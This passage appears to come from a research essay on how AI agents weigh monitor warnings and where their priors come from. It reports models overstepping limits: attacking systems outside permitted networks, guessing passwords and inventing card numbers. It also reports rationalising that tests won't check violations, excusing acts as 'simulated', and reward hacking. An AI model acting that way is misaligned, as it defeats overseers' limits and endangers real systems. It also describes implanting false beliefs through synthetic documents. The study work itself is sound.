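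The researcher needs all 16 conditions because an agent may have more than one assumption wrong. An agent with both the low prior in the first row and the low likelihood ratio in the second would stop at the 98th warning. Establishing the base rate alone would move the stop to the 50th warning, establishing the monitor's reliability alone would move it to the 9th, and establishing both would move it to the 5th. Detecting a rise from 50% to 80% in the share of runs that stop in time takes about 40 runs per condition, or 640 in total.

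The researcher should supply the facts through records of earlier jobs and their outcomes, all in the same layout. Stating the facts isn't enough, because models can repeat a fact without using it, as they did with the year. How the agent weighs consequences is a separate matter, since it can understand how bad the harm would be and still give it little weight. The researcher should also try telling the agent that it can stop without penalty. If it still carries on, an expected penalty for stopping is probably not the reason.

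As a separate check, the researcher can ask the agent for the probability of corruption, ideally in a copy of the run so that the question can't affect the agent's later behaviour. After seven warnings, only the agent in the bottom row should put it at 69%. An agent that never noticed the warnings, or that is continuing out of habit, wouldn't respond to any of the four corrections. In that case, the researcher could move the warnings into a user's message or restart the run without the agent's earlier actions.

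Any such test may give misleading results if the model suspects it is being tested. As described earlier, that suspicion can shift its behaviour in either direction. If the model thinks the records are fake, it may say they are corrupted and carry on, like the agent in the bottom row. The conditions can also differ in how suspicious they look. Seven separate monitors all raising the alarm may seem more staged than one monitor repeating itself, so the model could respond to the apparent staging rather than the independence of the warnings.

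Basing the job on real work should reduce the agent's suspicion, since scenarios built from real coding sessions produced the lowest suspicion readings in Anthropic's tests. The researcher should also measure suspicion in every condition, by asking the agent at the end of each run and by examining its internal activity where possible. If suspicion differs between two conditions, the researcher can't attribute a difference in when the agent stops to the prior, the warnings or the costs alone.

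## Tracing a prior to the training process

Measuring an agent's prior doesn't show where it came from. An expectation that most warnings are false could come from pretraining text, reinforcement learning or both. Researchers can look for the source in four ways: predicting behaviour from frequencies in the training text, searching for the training examples that contributed to an output, tracking how a behaviour changes during training, or changing the training and observing the result. Only the last directly tests whether something in the training caused the behaviour.

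### Predicting behaviour from frequencies

Language models learn by predicting internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this fact to predict where the models would fail. They expected models to do better when the task was common, when the correct answer was a probable piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input was probable. They expected these effects even on tasks with a single right answer, where probability should be irrelevant.

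Experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supported these predictions. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, though the two are equally complex. GPT-4 recovered "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

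A prior over sentences can produce such errors if the model reads the cipher unreliably. Suppose its reading favours the correct sentence over a rival by a likelihood ratio of 50, but the rival is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text. The posterior odds then favour the rival by 20 to 1. If the model decoded every letter reliably, the likelihood ratio would be so large that the prior would make no difference.

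A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It handled rare tasks about as well as common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. Even where accuracy was almost equal, o1 sometimes used more reasoning tokens on the rare version of a task. For example, it used far more to form acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9% accuracy) than from the first letters (100%). Newer models may show smaller effects.

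McCoy and colleagues made their predictions before running the tests, which makes the results more convincing than a pattern found afterwards. But some of the results could reflect skill rather than expectation, because a model that has seen many messages with a shift of 13 may simply have become better at decoding them. The effect of the answer's probability is better evidence of a prior, because the task stays the same.

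Van Adrichem and colleagues counted verb tenses in OLMo 2's training text. A similar study could count how often warnings in public training text turn out to be genuine. If models trained on text with more false alarms also discounted warnings more, the text would be a plausible source of the prior, though other differences between the models could still be responsible.

### Searching for the responsible examples

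An influence function estimates how much a model's output would change if a developer removed one example from its training data. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss on that example, meaning the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Removing the example and retraining would change the best parameters θ by approximately

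Δθ ≈ H⁻¹g

Multiplying this change by the gradient of the output gives the estimated effect on the output.

In the earlier example of 1,000 training episodes with warnings, 10 of them hazardous, the network has one parameter, q, which training sets to 1%. H is then 10/q² + 990/(1 − q)², or about 101,010, and g for a hazardous episode is −1/q, or −100. By the formula's estimate, removing one hazardous episode would lower q to 0.901%, which matches the exact answer of 9/999. Removing one harmless episode would raise q only to 1.001%.

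An influence ranking would therefore put the ten hazardous episodes at the top, although the 990 harmless ones keep the estimate low. A search for the few examples most responsible for a low prior can easily miss the cause, which is a large number of examples that each have a tiny effect. Adding up the individual effects doesn't always fix this. If a developer removed 500 harmless episodes, the formula would predict a q of 1.5%, while the exact answer is 10/500, or 2%.

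For a network with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every training example they want to compare, and calculating these for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as training on it once. The formula also assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss, which is rarely true of large models. To confirm a high score, researchers would have to retrain the model without the examples that received it.

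Searching the training text for passages that resemble an output takes much less compute. But a match doesn't show that the model learned the output from that passage, since it may have learned it from differently worded text. Outsiders can do either kind of search only when a developer releases the training data, as OLMo 2's developer did.

### Anthropic's search for the origin of biased reasoning

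After Claude models attacked real systems, Anthropic compared successive models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) to find where biased reasoning began. It built 12 simulated scenarios that had led Mythos 5 and other models to reason this way, such as hacking exercises in which a model could attack machines outside the permitted network. It ran each scenario five times per checkpoint, and another model graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

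Most of the older models, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8, averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview averaged 2.4 and Mythos 5 about 4. The newer Opus 5 averaged about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1, also newer, about 1.6. During reinforcement learning, Opus 5's average fell from 4.4 at an early checkpoint to 1.7 at a late one. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning at the time, so the improvement seems to have been a side effect of other changes.

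Mythos 5 therefore scored better than most of the older models, but it behaved much worse in the simulated version of its incident, taking a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21 to 39% for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Biased reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. Mythos 5 may have been more reckless, or better at finding ways to carry on.

The score may also count wrong priors as biased reasoning. In one of Anthropic's examples of a severe case, a model argues that the internet must be fake because certificates are dated 2026 and the real year is 2025. As in the Mythos 5 incident, a wrong prior about the date may be part of the cause.

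Anthropic next had a model search the training episodes and flag those in which Claude recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. The table shows the share of episodes flagged at three stages of reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
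| Middle | 2.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Late | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The most common form, in 42% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, was arguing that the tests would not check for a violation. None of the cases was nearly as severe as the Mythos 5 incident.

A separate search looked for episodes in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying its environment was simulated. These made up about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks that involved operating websites and applications. Some of these tasks had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried things like guessing passwords or making up card numbers. In this group of tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in it. Late in Opus 5's training, the rate was higher, at 0.21%, although Opus 5 behaved much better in the simulated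 incident.

Anthropic found no single root cause. Because the rates did not rise, it concluded that training did not seem to reward biased reasoning consistently.

### What a flat rate can hide

If reinforcement learning had regularly rewarded biased reasoning more than the alternatives, the flagged rate should have risen, other things being equal. The flat rates are evidence against that explanation. But the bias could still have originated before the first checkpoint, in pretraining or early in reinforcement learning, and later training may only have preserved it.

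A flat overall rate can also hide a growing tendency. Suppose a model gets stuck in 10% of episodes early in training and argues its way past a constraint in a quarter of those. Later, as a more skilled model, it gets stuck in only 5% but argues its way past the constraint in half of those. The flagged rate is 2.5% both times, although the model has become twice as likely to rationalise when it gets stuck. The rate can also miss an improvement. Opus 5's rate in training was 2.7% at both the early and the late stage, while its average score in the test scenarios improved from 4.4 to 1.7.

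Anthropic's search could also miss episodes that taught a model to expect simulations. The websites in those training tasks were simulated, so a model that concluded this was right, and the search counted only episodes in which the model also used this conclusion to excuse something. A model could learn to expect simulations from many well-behaved episodes, none of which the search would flag. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming a simulation when they are uncertain, because so many of their training environments are simulated.

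### Changing part of the training

Anthropic also ran a more direct test, comparing two continuations of training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning. One continuation included more alignment environments, which are training tasks that teach a model to respect limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the job impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The average biased-reasoning score fell from about 5.2 at the starting checkpoint to 2.8 with the additional environments and to 4.1 in the final Mythos 5.

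This is better evidence of a cause than the comparison between successive models, which differed in many ways. But it compares only one training run of each kind, and repeating the test scenarios doesn't reveal how much the result would vary if Anthropic trained the models again. The final Mythos 5 also learned under a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. An earlier version, trained with some alignment environments, did not have this penalty. If the continuation in the experiment also lacked it, the environments may not account for the whole difference. (Anthropic chose the version without the environments partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers removing them a mistake.)

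The experiment identifies something that reduces biased reasoning, but not necessarily what caused the bias. It also leaves open whether the model's prior changed. Rewarding a model for accepting failure may make it more willing to stop without changing how often it concludes that it is in a simulation. Both the prior and the behavior seem to have changed in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. They concluded less often than Mythos 5 that their environment was simulated, and when they did reach that conclusion, they were less likely to take severely harmful actions.

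In another test, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score. This version attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. Flawed training tasks can therefore produce this kind of attack. However, Mythos 5 was one of the eight, so the result doesn't show that reward hacking caused its behaviour in the real incident.

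### Teaching a model to update

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) changed how models respond to accumulating evidence. In their task, a simulated user picks one of three flights in each of five rounds, and the model must infer the user's preferences for departure time, duration, stops and price from these choices. An earlier paper on a flight recommendation task, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, had found that Gemma 2's performance did not improve as it received more information. Qiu and colleagues found the same for Gemma 2 9B, even with 30 rounds.

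They then fine-tuned three models in two ways. In oracle teaching, the model learned to imitate an assistant that always recommended the flight the user would choose. In Bayesian teaching, it learned to imitate a program that started by treating every set of preferences as equally likely, updated by Bayes' rule and recommended its best guess. The table shows how often each model recommended the right flight after the first and fifth rounds.

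| Model | Before fine-tuning | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, then 37% | 50%, then 61% | 57%, then 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, then 38% | 48%, then 62% | 57%, then 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, then 37% | 43%, then 53% | 55%, then 68% |

Guessing would give 33%. The Bayesian program itself scored 58% after the first round and 81% after the fifth.

The program makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than an oracle that is always right, probably because its answers are easier to learn from a limited number of examples. Its answers depend only on the evidence so far, while the right answer early in a conversation often depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed. With unlimited data, oracle teaching should lead to nearly the same recommendations, since the ideal predictor under log-loss gives each flight its posterior probability. Mistakes alone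 don't help, since Gemma reached only 45% when an oracle teacher recommended a wrong flight at random 40% of the time.

The improvement carried over to tasks the models had not trained on. After Bayesian teaching on flights, Gemma's final accuracy rose from 37% to 66% for hotels and from 54% to 73% for online shopping. Training a model to update properly in one domain can change how it uses evidence in others.

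Qiu and colleagues also looked at priors. Before fine-tuning, Gemma did worse with users whose preferences were further from the ones it expected. After Bayesian teaching, it no longer did. The researchers also gave the teaching program different priors. Gemma reached 76% when the program considered all preferences equally likely, 71% when its prior came from a language model, and 66% when it had the opposite prior. The test users' preferences were evenly spread, so Gemma may have done worse with the other two teachers because it had absorbed their priors. But those teachers may also have given worse recommendations to learn from. Checking which users each version of Gemma served badly would help separate these explanations. (Qiu and colleagues regard the three results as similar.)

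*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, examined what the teaching had changed inside Gemma. Gemma's recommendations matched the Bayesian program's 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after oracle teaching. Probes of its internal activity also recovered the program's beliefs about the user more accurately after Bayesian teaching. Transferring these internal beliefs into the oracle-taught model improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the Bayesian-taught model. The two kinds of teaching had therefore produced different beliefs and different ways of turning beliefs into recommendations, although both models had learned only from recommendations.

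### Implanted beliefs

Researchers can also give a model a belief and see how well it survives a challenge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they put the claim in a persuasive system prompt instead of training the model on it.

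Both methods led Llama to use most of the claims in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven. The results differed when the researchers challenged the claims. In one test, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another, a second model spent four turns arguing against the claim. Llama usually kept beliefs it had learned from the documents, but often abandoned the same beliefs when they came from the prompt.

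Implanted false beliefs in Qwen3-32B stayed about as strong however long the model reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, its reasoning described 350°F as common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

This stubbornness is not necessarily a reasoning error. A reader who had seen thousands of apparently independent documents agree on a temperature would be right to give little weight to one opponent in a debate. The debate also supplied only arguments and no new observations, such as a burnt cake. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were much more fragile, probably because far more of the original training contradicted them.

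*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training models on documents that agreed with a claim listed in a marked part of the prompt, so that the models would learn to believe whatever appeared there. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models still abandoned these beliefs under repeated objections more easily than beliefs learned from 10,000 documents without the prompt. An agent's assumption that its monitor is oversensitive may likewise be much harder to correct if it comes from training than if an operator wrote it in the prompt.

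### An experiment with false alarms

To find out how training shapes a model's response to warnings, researchers could train copies of one model, varying only how often warnings are genuine and how heavily stopping is penalised. They would then give each copy new jobs with unfamiliar monitors and make clear that stopping is no longer penalised. None of the experiments above did this. Qiu and colleagues varied a teacher's prior over users' preferences, and Anthropic varied how much a model practised accepting failure, but neither varied the false-alarm rate.

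The false-alarm and stopping-penalty environments described earlier suggest four versions of the training. Finishing without trouble gains 1 point, continuing into a hazard loses 9, and stopping scores either 0 or −6. In the test, the researchers would raise the loss from continuing into a hazard, L, and record when each copy started to stop. If a copy thinks a fraction h of warnings are genuine and expects a score of s for stopping, it should stop when

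L > (1 − h − s) / h

The table shows this threshold for three things a copy might have learned.

| Training | Learned the rate and accepts that stopping is free | Learned the rate but still expects the training penalty | Learned only what to do after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% genuine, no penalty | 99 | 99 | Never stops |
| 1% genuine, penalty | 99 | 699 | Never stops |
| 60% genuine, no penalty | 0.7 | 0.7 | Always stops |
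| 60% genuine, penalty | 0.7 | 10.7 | Never stops |

The copy in the bottom row carries on during training despite the high rate of genuine warnings, because the loss of 9 is below its threshold of 10.7. If it stops in the test even when little is at stake, it has learned the rate. If it stops only once the loss exceeds about 11, it has learned the rate but still acts as if there were a penalty. If it never stops, it has probably learned a habit of carrying on.

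With fixed penalties, a copy that learns only the habit can score as well as one that learns the rate. The researchers should therefore vary the penalties from episode to episode and show the copies the current values, or add training in predicting whether each warning is genuine. They should also repeat each version of the training several times, since two models trained in the same way can still behave differently.

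Varying the share of genuine warnings does not show whether a model has learned that hazards are rare or that the monitor is unreliable. Two more versions of the training could distinguish these. In the first, hazards occur in one episode in 1,000, and each independent warning has a likelihood ratio of 10. In the second, hazards occur in one episode in 100, and warnings are equally common whether or not there is a hazard. In both, about 1% of first warnings are genuine. After a second warning, a copy of the model that had learned the first pattern should raise its probability of a hazard to 9%, while a copy that had learned the second should keep it at 1%.
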